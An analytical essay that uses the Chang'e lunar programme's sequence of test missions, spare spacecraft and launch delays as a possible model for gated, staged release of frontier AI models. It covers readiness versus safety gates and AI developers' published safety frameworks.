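# The Chang'e Lunar Programme's Step-by-Step Test Missions as a Model for Staged AI Release

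## Test missions, gates and staged release

The Chang'e programme, China's series of robotic missions to the Moon, began in 2004. Its engineers have taken on progressively harder tasks, using early flights to test techniques that later flights would depend on. Companies that build the most capable AI models have adopted a superficially similar practice. They release some models to a few users first, and make wider access depend on tests of what the model can do and how well its safeguards hold. Can the lunar programme's practice of proving a technique before relying on it guide decisions about releasing AI models?

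Much depends on what the lunar planners do between steps, which is harder to see than the order of the flights.

### The Chang'e sequence

For *China's lunar and deep space exploration* (2019), Zhao and Wang interviewed three of the programme's leading figures about its three-step plan, "Orbiting, Landing and Returning", which was to be followed by a research station near the Moon's south pole. *Scientific objectives and payload configuration of the Chang'E-7 mission* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2023) goes through the missions one by one and places the polar work in a fourth phase.

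| Step | Missions, by year of launch | Main task |
|---|---|---|
| Orbit | Chang'e 1 (2007), Chang'e 2 (2010) | Map the Moon and survey a landing area |
| Land | Chang'e 3 (2013), Chang'e 4 (2018) | Land a rover on the near side, then on the far side |
| Return samples | Chang'e 5-T1 (2014), Chang'e 5 (2020) | Test the return capsule, then bring back lunar soil |
| Prepare a polar station | Chang'e 6 (2024), Chang'e 7 (2027 at the earliest), Chang'e 8 (planned for 2028) | Return far-side samples, survey the south pole, test the use of local materials |

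Chang'e 7 has not flown. Wang and colleagues expected it to launch in 2026, and it missed that year's window.

A technology demonstrator is a mission flown wholly or partly to prove techniques that a later mission will need. Chang'e 5-T1 is the clearest example in the table, since it carried a capsule around the Moon and back to Earth and collected no samples. Most of the others combined demonstration with science. Chang'e 7 has a full scientific programme, but according to Xinhua's *China prepares to launch Chang'e-7 lunar probe* (2026), it should also achieve breakthroughs in high-precision landing, legged movement, hopping and the exploration of craters that sunlight never reaches. A mission can also prepare for a later one by gathering information. Chang'e 2 provided a map of Chang'e 3's intended landing area by photographing it at resolutions as fine as 1.5 metres.

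Wang and colleagues list techniques that China has accumulated so far, including orbiting, landing, roving, drilling, take-off from the lunar surface, docking in lunar orbit and re-entry into the Earth's atmosphere. China also wants to land astronauts on the Moon by 2030, and Wang Xiang, a chief designer on that project, expects it to draw on what the Chang'e missions have achieved, according to China Daily's *China unveils detailed plan for manned moon landing* (2026).

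### How a frontier model reaches its users

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at the time its developer builds it. During training, a computer program adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, to improve the model's output. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

Evaluation means testing what a model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compared the published safety rules of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found that evaluations typically take place during training, before deployment and again after it.

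A developer's own staff often start using a model, for instance to write code, before any outsider sees it. The company may then offer access to chosen customers or researchers, and later to anyone who signs up. At all of these stages, the weights normally stay on computers that the developer controls or rents. If something goes wrong, the company can add a filter, cut off an account or switch the model off, though it can't undo harm already done.

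A developer loses that control once it releases a model's weights for download. People can then copy the weights, run them where they like, and retrain them to remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot recall them. Theft would have much the same effect, and eleven of the twelve policies that METR compared include measures to prevent unauthorized people from obtaining the weights.

Staged release means giving access to a model, or to larger versions of it, in steps. OpenAI released increasingly large versions of GPT-2 during 2019, while other developers have gradually given more users access to a single model. Few models pass through every stage, and most commercial ones never reach the last. Holding a model back from the public does not remove all the risk. Under its rules, OpenAI requires safeguards during development for models that reach a "Critical" level of ability, whether or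 not it plans to release them.

### A sequence is not yet a gate

Both of these paths are sequences in which B follows A. A gate adds the rule that B may not begin unless A succeeds. As long as everything goes well, a sequence with a gate looks the same as one without.

A gate is a decision point at which the next step goes ahead only if a stated condition is met. It has four parts: the condition, the evidence, someone who decides, and a consequence if the decision is no. Gates are common in industry. *Stage-Gate*, a guide from the British innovation network KTN, describes a method that Robert Cooper developed in the 1980s for managing new products. At a gate, a team might have to present a forecast of market growth of at least 6% a year. The project then gets more money and moves on, goes back for more work, or is cancelled.

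NASA has no part in Chang'e, but its detailed published rules for its own projects show all four parts of a gate together. NASA (2013) describes its "key decision points" as gates through which projects must pass. The condition for passing the one before launch is that the project and all its supporting systems are ready for a safe and successful launch, with acceptable risk and within the agreed cost and schedule (NASA, 2024). The evidence comes from formal readiness reviews, whose results the project manager and the chair of an independent board present to senior management. One official, the Decision Authority, then decides, and a signed memorandum records the decision. NASA (2019) explains that a project that fails may correct its faults and try again, or NASA may end it. A project may also pass on the understanding that it will resolve certain problems by an agreed date, so real gates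 are a little less strict than the definition.

It is unclear whether the Chang'e programme has gates between its missions or only an order. *Lunar Exploration* (2014), a scientific review from the time when Chang'e 3 had just landed, expected Chang'e 5 to bring back samples "depending on the success of the earlier missions". The review doesn't specify a condition or who would apply it, so the phrase may only be a sensible forecast by people outside the programme. All seven probes so far have done their main job, so we can't tell from the programme's record whether a failure would have stopped the next flight. The phases also overlapped, since Chang'e 5-T1, from the sample-return phase, flew four years before Chang'e 4 made the second landing.

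Official announcements tend to describe sequences too. In November 2026 a spokesperson for the China Manned Space Agency said that joint exercises with a new rocket and crewed spacecraft would come before a test flight of the larger Long March-10 rocket. Xinhua's *China steadily advances lunar exploration endeavors* (2026) reports this order but no condition for moving from one step to the next, though there may well be one.

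Physics determines some of the order of the Chang'e missions. The Moon blocks direct radio contact with its far side, so a relay satellite has to be in place before a lander there can communicate with Earth. No comparable constraint stops a company from releasing an untested AI model, so someone has to set up any release gate and then keep to it.

China publicly stopped one lunar mission, Chang'e 7, at a gate before launch. On 19 August 2026, crews moved the probe and its rocket to the launch area at Wenchang, on the island of Hainan. Four days later, on the eve of the launch, the China Manned Space Agency announced that the probe "does not meet launch conditions" and could not fly in that year's window, according to Xinhua's *China's Chang'e-7 launch will not proceed in planned window this year* (2026). The agency presumably also made the decision. Scientific American's *China delays ambitious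 Chang’e 7 moon mission until 2027* (2026) reports that the mission must wait until at least 2027. The public knows almost nothing about which condition the probe failed to meet or what evidence the decision rested on, because the agency referred to a "comprehensive assessment" and, as Newsday noted, did not elaborate.

According to Scientific American, a typhoon was a likely factor. If so, the spacecraft may have been fit to fly. The wait is long because the probe runs mainly on solar power. In *What Delayed China's Moon Mission?*, the space journalist Leonard David (2026) cites a Chinese broadcaster's estimate that the light is especially favourable for only about 100 days a year.

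### Readiness gates and safety gates

A project passes a readiness gate by showing that a system can do what the next step requires. China Daily lists a landing and take-off test of Lanyue, the lunar lander for China's crewed programme, among the major tests completed. The test is evidence that Lanyue can land, as it will need to do with astronauts aboard.

A safety gate instead requires evidence that a system lacks a dangerous ability or that its safeguards are adequate. AI companies set out such gates in safety frameworks, which are published rules linking capability thresholds to safeguards and decisions. A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, at which the developer says stronger safeguards are needed. One of OpenAI's thresholds, which METR quotes, concerns biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches the "High" level if it gives a novice (anyone with a basic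 relevant technical background) meaningful help towards creating a known threat, compared with what that person could have done with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI commits to not deploying such a model until it has sufficiently reduced the risks.

A developer can test whether a model is that helpful by running an uplift trial, in which some novices attempt a task with the model and others without it. Anthropic ran such trials on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and also tested whether the model could automate some of the work of acquiring a pathogen.

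A lander that does well at a readiness gate goes forward, but a model that does well on a weapons test at a safety gate has to wait for safeguards. One soft landing proves that a craft can land, though not how reliably, whereas no number of unhelpful answers proves that a model could not have helped, because the testers may have asked badly or given up early. METR found that seven of the twelve policies address this problem by stating an intention to test in ways that do not underestimate the model. A developer can also pass a safety gate by adding safeguards. This looks more like a readiness test, since the developer can show a safeguard working, but the safeguard has to keep working against people who are trying to get round it.

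The word "safety" means different things in the two fields. Xinhua's English version of the Chang'e 7 announcement uses "absolute mission success" where Scientific American has "absolute safety". The two phrases mean nearly the same thing for a probe with nobody on board, but a language model can be dangerous because it works exactly as its makers hoped.

NASA also reviews safety separately before launches, in a safety and mission success review where its safety, engineering and medical managers can agree or object. AI developers also check whether their products work, but they have written special frameworks mostly for safety gates, and many of those gates are incomplete by the four-part definition. If a policy has a capability threshold but no condition for halting deployment, it is unclear what the developer will do when a model reaches the threshold. By METR's counts from December 2025,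 eight of the twelve policies had both, while Cohere's and NVIDIA's had neither.

### What a useful precedent would have to share

A precedent for staged AI release can come from outside computing, but it needs gates, meaning conditions that must be met before the next step. Preferably, some of those gates have stopped a step that people badly wanted to take. If every test succeeded and every next mission flew, a programme is weak evidence of what its managers would have done after a failed test. The conditions should also be known in enough detail for others to copy, because a general reference to "launch conditions" is not much help to someone drafting a rule for AI models.

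A trial has to resemble what comes after it. A capsule returning from the Moon on a test flight passes through the same atmosphere as the next capsule. For staged release to work in the same way, a trial with a few hundred trusted users would have to help predict what happens with millions of strangers, and tests on one model would have to help predict how the next, more capable one will behave. How well they do this is an empirical question, and the answer could differ from one danger to another.

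Bad results also have to arrive early enough for the developer to act on them and prevent harm. This favours steps that the developer can reverse. It also means that a gate just before general access comes too late to prevent any harm from internal use.

If a space agency skips a test and its lander crashes, the agency bears most of the loss, so it has a strong incentive to be cautious. An AI developer that runs a weak test for dangerous abilities is more likely to pass its own gate, and much of the resulting harm may fall on outsiders. Applying the Chang'e precedent to AI would therefore require an added safeguard, such as a decision-maker who does not gain from approving a release.

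If Chang'e meets only some of these requirements, it would be a precedent for only part of the decision, perhaps for how to space the steps and what to test early. The standard for what counts as safe enough would have to come from other sources.

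## Chang'e 1 to 4: spare spacecraft and the first landings

For its first four Chang'e missions, China used two basic designs, an orbiter and a lander, and built two of each. The second was a backup that could repeat the mission if the first failed, or fly a different one if it succeeded. The first orbiter and the first lander both did their main jobs, and the planners gave each backup a harder mission.

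### A spare orbiter becomes a test mission

Chang'e 1 launched on 24 October 2007. From an orbit 200 km above the Moon, it photographed the whole surface at a resolution of 120 metres. According to Wenhui Daily (2024), the satellite finished the photography by July 2008, completed its planned one-year mission that October, and then carried out more than ten extra tests. Controllers deliberately crashed it into the Moon in March 2009.

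Planners had added an identical backup of Chang'e 1 to the project in December 2004, and engineers finished it in 2007, according to Qilu Evening News' *载人登月或在10年后* (2010). On 24 June 2008, while Chang'e 1 was still operating, officials met to discuss the spare. The next day, reviewers concluded that it should become a test satellite for the landings, the programme's second phase, and that its goals should centre on the techniques needed for them. The China Academy of Space Technology (CAST), which built the satellite, finished a revised plan in July.

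The spare, now called Chang'e 2, had become a technology demonstrator, though its builders left much of it unchanged. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2013), in *嫦娥二号卫星技术试验分系统设计与实现*, describe its test equipment as the only subsystem with an entirely new design. This subsystem contained most of the satellite's newly developed devices. Engineers were therefore testing them on a type of satellite that had already worked at the Moon, which should have made faults easier to trace.

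### What Chang'e 2 tested

Chang'e 3 would have to fly straight to the Moon, brake close to it, drop to a height of 15 km and land. Chang'e 2, launched on 1 October 2010, did all of this except land. Programme officials had set six engineering goals for the flight, and Zhengzhou Evening News' *“嫦娥”奔月 十大目标* (2010) lists them with the reasons for each.

Chang'e 2's launch tested the route planned for Chang'e 3. Chang'e 1 had orbited the Earth before setting off for the Moon, and its trip took about 13 days, according to China Daily (2010). Chang'e 2's rocket sent it directly towards the Moon, a method called direct injection, which cut the trip to about 112 hours. Any mistake in planning this trajectory would come to light before there was a lander on board. The flight was a better test of the route than of the rocket, because Chang'e 2 used a Long March 3C, which has two boosters, while Chang'e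 3 needed the more powerful 3B, which has four. The two versions still share most of their electrical equipment, as the rocket engineer Li Dan explained in Zhengzhou Evening News' *长三丙运载能力达到3800公斤* (2010).

A probe has to brake as it passes the Moon to enter lunar orbit, and if it brakes too little it flies on into space. Chang'e 3 would have to brake only 100 km above the surface. Chang'e 2 did so on 6 October, entering a long, narrow orbit with its lowest point at that height (Lakdawalla, 2010, *Chang'E 2 update*). It then settled into a circular orbit at 100 km, where its long stay also gave engineers measurements to correct their model of the heat a spacecraft receives from the Moon.

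The next manoeuvre took Chang'e 2 into an orbit that ranged from 100 km down to 15 km, the height from which Chang'e 3 would begin its landing. The low point had to lie over the landing area on the near side, so the engine had to fire over the far side, out of sight of the Earth, where nobody could correct the burn. Engineers used Chang'e 2 to rehearse this procedure and to practise calculating the new orbit quickly afterwards, because a lander begins its descent relying only on the position and speed supplied from the ground. Controllers put Chang'e 2 into the low orbit on 26 October and again in May 2011, according to the online mission directory eoPortal's *Chang'e-2 (Lunar-2 Mission of China) / CE-2*.

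Chang'e 2 also carried a radio for the X-band, a range of frequencies that allows faster communication than the S-band Chang'e 1 had used. The radio was meant to test whether China's new X-band ground equipment could track and command a distant probe before Chang'e 3 had to rely on it. Chang'e 2 had an S-band radio as well, so the trial did not put the satellite at risk.

Another goal was to test a camera for filming a descent, a new error-correcting code, and faster data transmission, at 6 megabits per second in normal use and 12 in a trial. Officials justified these tests as preparation for later missions in general, although Chang'e 3 did carry a descent camera.

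The last goal was to photograph Chang'e 3's intended landing area from the 15 km low point. eoPortal gives the coverage as 100% at a resolution of 7 metres and 71% at 1.5 metres. Planners could not have seen a crater 50 metres wide using Chang'e 1's map alone.

This left the last 15 km of the descent untested in flight, along with the lander's engine, height sensors and legs. Chang'e 2 had met its goals by April 2011 with 520 kg of propellant left, so controllers sent it to a point 1.5 million km from the Earth and then past the asteroid Toutatis, partly to test China's tracking network over longer distances.

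### Chang'e 3 comes down

Chang'e 3 took off on 2 December 2013 and repeated the rehearsed steps. It braked into a 100 km orbit on 6 December and dropped to the 100 by 15 km orbit four days later. On 14 December it began its powered descent, in which the engine does all the braking because the Moon has no air to slow a parachute. *嫦娥三号着陆器动力下降的制导导航与控制* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2014), written by the engineers responsible for guiding the craft, sets out seven stages. The heights below are as planned, and the times are from the actual flight.

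| Stage | Height | Time | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main braking | 15 to 3 km | 487 s | The engine cut the speed from 1.7 km per second to roughly 70 metres per second |
| Rapid adjustment | 3 to 2.4 km | 16 s | The lander turned nearly upright and reduced its thrust |
| Approach | 2.4 km to 100 m | 125 s | It descended at 45 degrees while a camera looked for large obstacles |
| Hover | 100 m | 16 s | A laser scanned the ground in three dimensions and the computer picked a safe spot |
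| Avoidance | 100 to 30 m | 22 s | The lander moved over that spot |
| Slow descent | 30 to 2 m | 19 s | It removed any remaining sideways motion |
| Free fall | Last 2 m | – | The engine shut off and the lander dropped |

The lander did all of this without help from the ground. Main braking used most of the propellant, and the whole descent burned about 1.4 tonnes, half the craft's mass at the start. Engineers could not predict the engine's exact performance, so the computer kept estimating it from the measured acceleration and adjusted its aim to match.

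At first the lander calculated its position using only its own motion sensors and a starting position and velocity supplied by the ground, accurate to about 1 km and 1 metre per second. Errors in such a calculation grow with time. Towards the end of main braking, the computer began to correct its height estimate with laser and microwave measurements, and later its speed estimate as well. It stopped using both kinds of measurement in the final metres because dust thrown up by the exhaust could have distorted them. The lander touched down within 1 km of the predicted point, against a requirement of 6 km.

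Chang'e 2's pictures had helped planners choose a landing region, and the lander used its camera and laser to avoid obstacles too small to show on a map made from orbit. The rover had to cope with even smaller obstacles.

### What stopped Yutu, and what changed

The rover, Yutu, drove onto the surface on 15 December. On 25 January 2014, as the two-week lunar night approached, China announced a mechanical problem, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *China Clarifies Yutu's Problem, But Not Its Future*. The rover restarted on 12 February and its instruments worked, but it could not drive. According to The Planetary Society's *Brief Yutu update*, Ye Peijian, who had been Chang'e 1's chief designer, traced the problem to a control circuit in the driving unit.

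That July, Zhang Yuhua, one of Chang'e 3's deputy chief designers, said in Xinhua's *Lunar Rock Collisions behind Yutu Damage* (2014) that experts initially thought Yutu had probably been damaged by knocking against stones. Engineers had tested it in Beijing, Shanghai and the desert of north-western China, expecting about four stones larger than 20 cm in every 100 square metres. The landing site had far more, and Zhang called it "almost like a gravel field". Xinmin Weekly's *跨越* (2026), a later profile of Zhang, reports that a stone damaged a cable and that Yutu never got beyond 114.8 metres.

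The ground tests had followed a forecast that turned out to be wrong. Chang'e 2 could not have corrected it, because a picture with a resolution of 1.5 metres doesn't show a 20 cm stone. Jia, Sun and colleagues (2020) acknowledge in their review of planetary rover technology, *星球车技术发展综述*, that engineers generally struggle to decide what conditions a ground test should reproduce, because they don't know the surface exactly. Developers who test AI models before release face the same difficulty.

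In an article on the builder's website, CAST (2019), the chief designer Sun Zezhou listed three changes to the next rover, Yutu-2, that address the fault. His team improved the wiring layout, added short-circuit protection, and isolated the parts from one another so that one fault would not affect the whole system. Yutu-2 can also sleep and resume work without instructions, but another designer attributed this to the difficulty of communicating with the far side. The rover is 2 kg lighter than its predecessor, mainly because an instrument replaced the robotic arm.

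The article doesn't describe the new circuits or how engineers tested them. Sun also co-wrote the rover review and a 2019 account of Chang'e 4's design, but neither technical paper discusses the wiring. There is therefore good evidence that the changes were made, but little detail about them. Jia and colleagues note that by 2020 Yutu-2 had worked for longer than any other lunar rover. It drove over different ground from Yutu, so its long life is only weak evidence that the new wiring would have saved Yutu.

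### The spare lander goes to the far side

In February 2011, the China National Space Administration (CNSA) paper *China's Lunar Exploration Program* (2011) still described Chang'e 4 only as Chang'e 3's backup. After Chang'e 3 landed, the spare had no obvious task. A chart in CNSA's *Chinese Lunar Exploration Program* (2014) shows it flying sometime between 2015 and 2017. The following February, CNSA's *Progress of Chinese Lunar Exploration Program* (2015) listed it as still under study, for use on the Moon or possibly another body. Xinmin Weekly dates its assignment to the far side to 2015.

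No spacecraft had landed on the far side of the Moon. To stay in contact with a lander there, China first had to position a relay satellite, Queqiao. A satellite in low lunar orbit would have made a poor relay because it would pass over the lander only briefly and sometimes lose contact for days. *嫦娥四号探测器系统任务设计*, by Chang'e 4's designers Ye, Sun and colleagues (2019), explains why they chose a point beyond the Moon instead. The gravity of the Earth and the Moon there balances the outward force on a satellite that circles the Earth in step with the Moon, so the satellite needs little fuel to stay nearby. Queqiao loops around this point widely enough to keep both the Earth and the far side in view.

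Queqiao needed a large antenna because it operated about 80,000 km from the Moon. The antenna was 4.2 metres across and folded for launch, and the satellite had to keep it pointed to within 0.2 degrees. There was no spare if it failed to open. China launched Queqiao on 21 May 2018 and the lander on 8 December, according to CNSA's *Introduction to chang'e-4 mission* (2019). Between the launches, engineers tested the satellite in its working orbit and found it ready to relay signals. The flight plan included another test of the link once the lander was orbiting the Moon.

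Chang'e 4 was a copy of a lander that had worked, but it couldn't land in the same way. The ground under Chang'e 3's approach had varied in height by about 3 km, compared with about 7 km on the far side, where the lander's height readings would have jumped around as it passed over ridges and craters. Ye and colleagues redesigned the descent so that the craft lost its sideways speed by a height of about 6 km and then came almost straight down, with its sensors pointing at one small patch of ground. They also modified those sensors, partly because far-side soil reflects microwaves less well.

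The relay introduced a delay of tens of seconds at a critical point in a descent that lasts about 700 seconds. The engineers therefore programmed the lander to handle faults that had previously required a decision from the ground. Because so much had changed, Chang'e 3's success was weaker evidence for Chang'e 4 than the latter's origin as a backup suggests, and the landing on 3 January 2019 was partly a first test.

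### Did each mission gate the next?

Wenhui Daily describes each phase of the programme as laying the foundation for the next. That alone describes a sequence, not gates.

The timing of one decision does suggest that approval of the second phase depended on Chang'e 1. The State Council, China's cabinet, approved the phase only after the spacecraft was in orbit around the Moon. Xinhua's *China approves 2nd-phase lunar probe program* (2008) reported the approval on 26 March 2008. Chang'e 1 still had seven months of its planned year left, so it must have met any condition for approval early in its mission. Ye Peijian had also already given 2013 as the date for a landing.

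CNSA seems to have counted missions as successful early. In its 2011 slides, it treats the publication of Chang'e 1's first image, a month after launch, as the mark of success for the first phase. In its 2015 slides, it counts Chang'e 3 as complete on 15 December 2013, when the lander and rover photographed each other. The rover, Yutu, broke down about six weeks later, but that made no difference by CNSA's standard, and *China Lunar Exploration Program* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2019) includes Chang'e 3 among five successful missions. Anyone writing a gate for an AI release would also have to decide how long a system must work before it passes.

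The phases overlapped in development as well as in flight, although CNSA's dates conflict. The 2011 slides list the third phase, the return of samples, as starting in 2015, after the second phase ends. The 2014 chart lists it as starting in 2011, more than two years before China's first Moon landing. The 2011 slides contain clear date errors, placing Chang'e 2's first braking at the Moon in June 2010, before its launch, and the approval of Chang'e 1's mission in January 2010, after it had ended. The 2015 slides also contain mistakes, including the wrong year for Chang'e 3's launch, but they give the same 2011 start for the third phase's development as the 2014 chart. They also list Chang'e 5, the sample-return mission, as entering initial manufacture in December 2012. The programme may have planned to start the third phase in 2015 and then brought the date forward.

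Missions also overlapped within the second phase. Work on Chang'e 2 and Chang'e 3 began in the same year, 2008, and by February 2011 initial production of Chang'e 3 was under way while Chang'e 2 was still on its main mission. Engineers therefore did not wait for one mission's results before starting to build the next. They may still have needed those results before launching it, and the dates are compatible with a gate at that point. With a gate that late, they would have risked having to rebuild hardware after a bad result.

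The programme had measurable standards, such as the requirement that Chang'e 3 touch down at less than 3.8 metres per second vertically and 1 metre per second sideways. Experts also questioned the engineers before Chang'e 4 flew, and Xinmin Weekly reports that Zhang Yuhua's team ran 144 tests and answered every question. This suggests that there were readiness gates within missions, but there is less evidence of gates between them. CNSA's presentations from 2011, 2014, 2015 and 2019 include no result that one mission had to achieve before the next could go ahead.

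Queqiao is the clearest case of one launch depending on another. The planners had good reason to hold the lander back until the satellite had passed its tests, whether or not a written rule required it.

The spares also suggest that the planners had decided in advance to repeat a failed step before attempting a harder one, though they never had to. They committed to a second satellite three years before Chang'e 1 flew, even though it was presumably expensive. Chang'e 1's mission cost 1 billion to 1.4 billion yuan, then about $143 million to $200 million, according to Xinhua.

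## Chang'e 5: a test flight, a rocket failure and a three-year delay

The Chang'e planners intended to launch Chang'e 5, which was to bring lunar soil back to Earth, in November 2017, and had already flown a successful test mission for it. But in 2017 the type of rocket it needed failed while carrying a satellite. This was the first failure that forced the planners to choose between waiting and taking a serious risk with the next mission. They waited, and Chang'e 5 launched in November 2020.

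### Four hard steps

Chang'e 5 had a mass of 8.2 tonnes and consisted of four craft launched together. According to eoPortal's *Chang'e-5 (China's Lunar Sample Return Mission) / CE-5*, an orbiter would carry the others to the Moon and stay in orbit with the return capsule while a lander went down with a small ascender on its roof. Once the lander had collected some soil, the ascender would carry it up to the orbiter and transfer it to the capsule. The orbiter would then fly home and release the capsule about 5,000 km from the Earth.

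*The Lunar Orbit Phasing and Rendezvous Tests of Chang'e-5 Reentry Flight Experiment*, a paper by Li, Xie and colleagues, flight controllers in Beijing, lists four main technical difficulties for Chang'e 5: sampling, lift-off from the Moon, rendezvous and docking in lunar orbit, and the high-speed return to Earth. Landing is not on the list. Chang'e 3 had already landed on the Moon, and Chang'e 5's lander had the same basic structure.

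The test mission, Chang'e 5-T1, covered one of the four difficulties almost completely and part of another.

| Step | What Chang'e 5-T1 tested | What remained for Chang'e 5 to try first |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Nothing | Drilling, scooping and packing the soil |
| Lift-off from the Moon | Nothing | The whole step |
| Rendezvous and docking | Orbit changes, ending about 50 km from an imaginary target | The final approach, docking and transfer of the soil |
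| High-speed return | The journey home, re-entry and landing | Doing it with samples on board |

Cost may have influenced this choice as much as difficulty did. Engineers would have had to send most of Chang'e 5 to the Moon to test lift-off or docking there. To test the return, they needed only a capsule and a spacecraft to carry it. They used an orbiter based on the Chang'e 1 and 2 design, according to Lakdawalla (2014), in *Chang'e 5 test vehicle "Xiaofei" lands successfully*. She guessed that Chang'e 4 would test some of the sample-handling equipment, but that lander went to the far side on a different mission.

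### Skip re-entry

A capsule returning from the Moon enters the atmosphere at about 11 km per second, compared with a little under 8 for one returning from low Earth orbit. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so each kilogram of the lunar capsule has about twice as much energy to lose, and most of that energy turns into heat.

In a skip re-entry, the capsule loses the energy in two passes. It first enters at a shallow angle, and the thin upper air slows it and heats its shield. The capsule flies slightly tilted, so the air also pushes it upwards, and this lift carries it back out of the atmosphere. It coasts without further heating, then falls in again at a lower speed and opens its parachutes. The capsule may overheat if it first enters too steeply, but if the angle is too shallow, it keeps too much speed after the skip and overshoots its landing area. Thrusters set its orientation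 before entry, and it steers by adjusting its lift.

Engineers can test a heat shield on the ground, but they can't easily reproduce a whole skip re-entry. Chang'e 5-T1 launched on 24 October 2014, Beijing time, on a path that looped behind the Moon and back to Earth without entering lunar orbit. On 1 November its capsule skipped once off the atmosphere and came down in Inner Mongolia, where searchers found it within minutes.

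The test flight closely resembled the later sample return. Its capsule had a mass of about 335 kg, compared with roughly 300 kg for the one that brought back the soil, and both landed in the same region. The test also took place three years before Chang'e 5's planned launch, which left time to change the design if the capsule had burned up.

### One craft in two roles

The capsule's landing completed the main mission, but the service module that had carried it still had plenty of fuel. Controllers sent the module 540,000 km from Earth, then to the Lagrange point beyond the Moon where the relay satellite Queqiao would later work. In January 2015 they put it into lunar orbit to rehearse Chang'e 5's rendezvous.

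On the real mission, the orbiter would adjust its path to get into position for the rendezvous while the lander collected soil. The ascender would then take off into a low orbit and climb to meet the orbiter. Controllers had only one craft in 2015, so they used it to rehearse the orbiter's manoeuvres in February and the ascender's in March.

The orbiter's task was mainly timing. A craft in a higher orbit takes longer to go round, so controllers can shift it along its path by raising it, waiting for some laps and lowering it again. The module began in a circular orbit 200 km above the surface. On 6 February controllers sped it up by 22.25 metres per second, which raised one side of the orbit. The next day they corrected the low point with a small burn. Eighteen laps after the first burn, they slowed the module by 23.6 metres per second to make the orbit circular again.

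The controllers then waited about a month, until the module's orbit was again aligned as Chang'e 5's would be. In early March they lowered the module into the same orbit that the ascender would enter after lift-off, with a perilune, or lowest point, of 18 km. From there the module had to reach a "virtual target", a moving point that they had calculated, with no spacecraft at it.

The module did this in two days with four burns. The first raised the orbit's low point, the second corrected its tilt, and the other two made it almost circular at about 210 km. The module was meant to finish 50 km ahead of the target and almost 10 km above it. Lower orbits are faster, so a real orbiter in the target's place would have caught up at about 12 metres per second.

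After each burn, controllers measured the new orbit and recalculated the burns that were left. Li and colleagues report these results, among others:

| Part of the rehearsal | Measure | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting as orbiter | Average height | 200 km | 199.8 km |
| | Position along the orbit | 246.5° | 247.8° |
| Entering the ascender's starting orbit | Perilune | 18 km | 17.935 km |
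| | Highest point | 180 km | 180.186 km |
| Acting as ascender | Distance ahead of the target | 50 km | 48 km |
| | Height above the target | 9.4 km | 9.7 km |
| | Distance to the side | 0 km | 0.2 km |

The perilune was only 65 metres off target, the most impressive figure here, but precision mattered least in this part of the rehearsal because the controllers were only setting up a starting point. According to the paper, this orbit did not need to be exact.

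The orbiter's position along its path mattered more. The module missed by 1.3 degrees, which is about 44 km or 28 seconds of flight. This was slightly more than the 1 degree that the controllers treated as the allowable error in their formula for planning the last burn. They still describe the results as very good, and the 1-degree figure was probably a weight in a calculation rather than a pass mark. The paper gives targets for each manoeuvre but doesn't specify a result that would have held Chang'e 5 back.

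The rehearsal tested the orbital calculations, the tracking and the controllers. It ended 48 km from an empty point in space, so it could not test the sensors that would guide the final approach or the three claws that one craft would use to grip the other. Between 30 August and 2 September, the module also photographed the planned landing area from a height of 30 km, according to Lakdawalla (2015), in *Chang'e 5 test vehicle maps future sample return site*.

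### The rocket fails

Chang'e 5-T1 couldn't test the rocket that Chang'e 5 would use, because it flew on a smaller one, the Long March 3C. Chang'e 5 needed the new Long March 5, which has almost twice the capacity of China's most powerful older rocket. Chang'e 5 weighed 8.2 tonnes, which SpaceNews gives as the Long March 5's limit for a flight to the Moon, and no other Chinese rocket could carry it.

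The first Long March 5 flew in November 2016. China declared the launch a success, although a problem with the rocket forced its upper stage to burn longer than planned. The second took off on 2 July 2017 with Shijian-18, a 7.5-tonne experimental communications satellite, the heaviest China had launched. TalkSatellite's *Long March-5 Y2 Launch Unsuccessful* describes this flight as the rocket's last test before Chang'e 5.

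The rocket lost thrust 346 seconds after lift-off and fell into the sea with the satellite. Its first stage has two YF-77 engines, which burn liquid hydrogen with liquid oxygen. Hot gas spins turbines that drive the pumps feeding these propellants into the engines. Investigators concluded that the exhaust structure of one of these turbines had failed under "complex thermal conditions", SpaceNews reported in April 2018.

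By 2017 engineers had fired YF-77 engines on the ground for more than 38,000 seconds in total, while a single flight requires about 500. The fault still caused a failure on only the second flight. If the ground tests did not reproduce the heat around the engine in flight, the engineers had much the same problem as those who tested the Yutu rover on the assumption that it would meet fewer stones than it did.

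### Two and a half years on the ground

Li Dong, the rocket's chief designer, told Global Times (2019) that his team spent more than 100 days locating the fault and more than 180 days confirming it by experiment. The State Administration of Science, Technology and Industry for National Defense (SASTIND), which oversees China's space activities, published the cause on 16 April 2018. By then engineers had modified the engine and test-fired it, and SASTIND said the changes worked.

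SASTIND also changed the order of flights. The third Long March 5, originally intended for Chang'e 5, would instead carry Shijian-20, a replacement for the lost satellite. If that flight went well, the fourth rocket would launch Chang'e 5, according to Zhao's *Scientists find solutions to keep rockets working* (2018).

The third flight was planned for late 2018 and then for July 2019, but missed both dates. In June 2019 SpaceNews reported that the two ships that transport the rocket had not moved since early April. Officials gave no explanation, and people close to the industry told the outlet that the authorities were discouraging online discussion. The following month China Youth Daily reported that engineers had recently made a "substantial" redesign of the turbopump, adding guide vanes and replacing stainless steel with nickel-based alloys. The engine that eventually flew therefore differed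 from the one the administration had judged fixed in April 2018.

The third Long March 5 launched on 27 December 2019 and put Shijian-20 into its planned orbit. In the 908 days since the failure, the team had held more than 600 seminars and run at least 1,000 experiments and tests, according to Zhao's *Roaring rocket lifts satellite into space* (2019). The new rocket had about 200 technical improvements. Spaceflight Now's *Successful Long March 5 launch paves way for new Chinese space missions* (2019) reports that the redesign had forced officials to scrap engine parts already in stock, and that the rocket flew the profile planned for the one that failed.

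### The soil comes back

Chang'e 5 launched on 24 November 2020 and landed on the Moon on 1 December. Its ascender took off two days later and docked with the orbiter on 6 December. The return capsule skipped off the atmosphere, as the test capsule had in 2014, and landed in Inner Mongolia on 17 December with 1,731 grams of lunar soil and rock.

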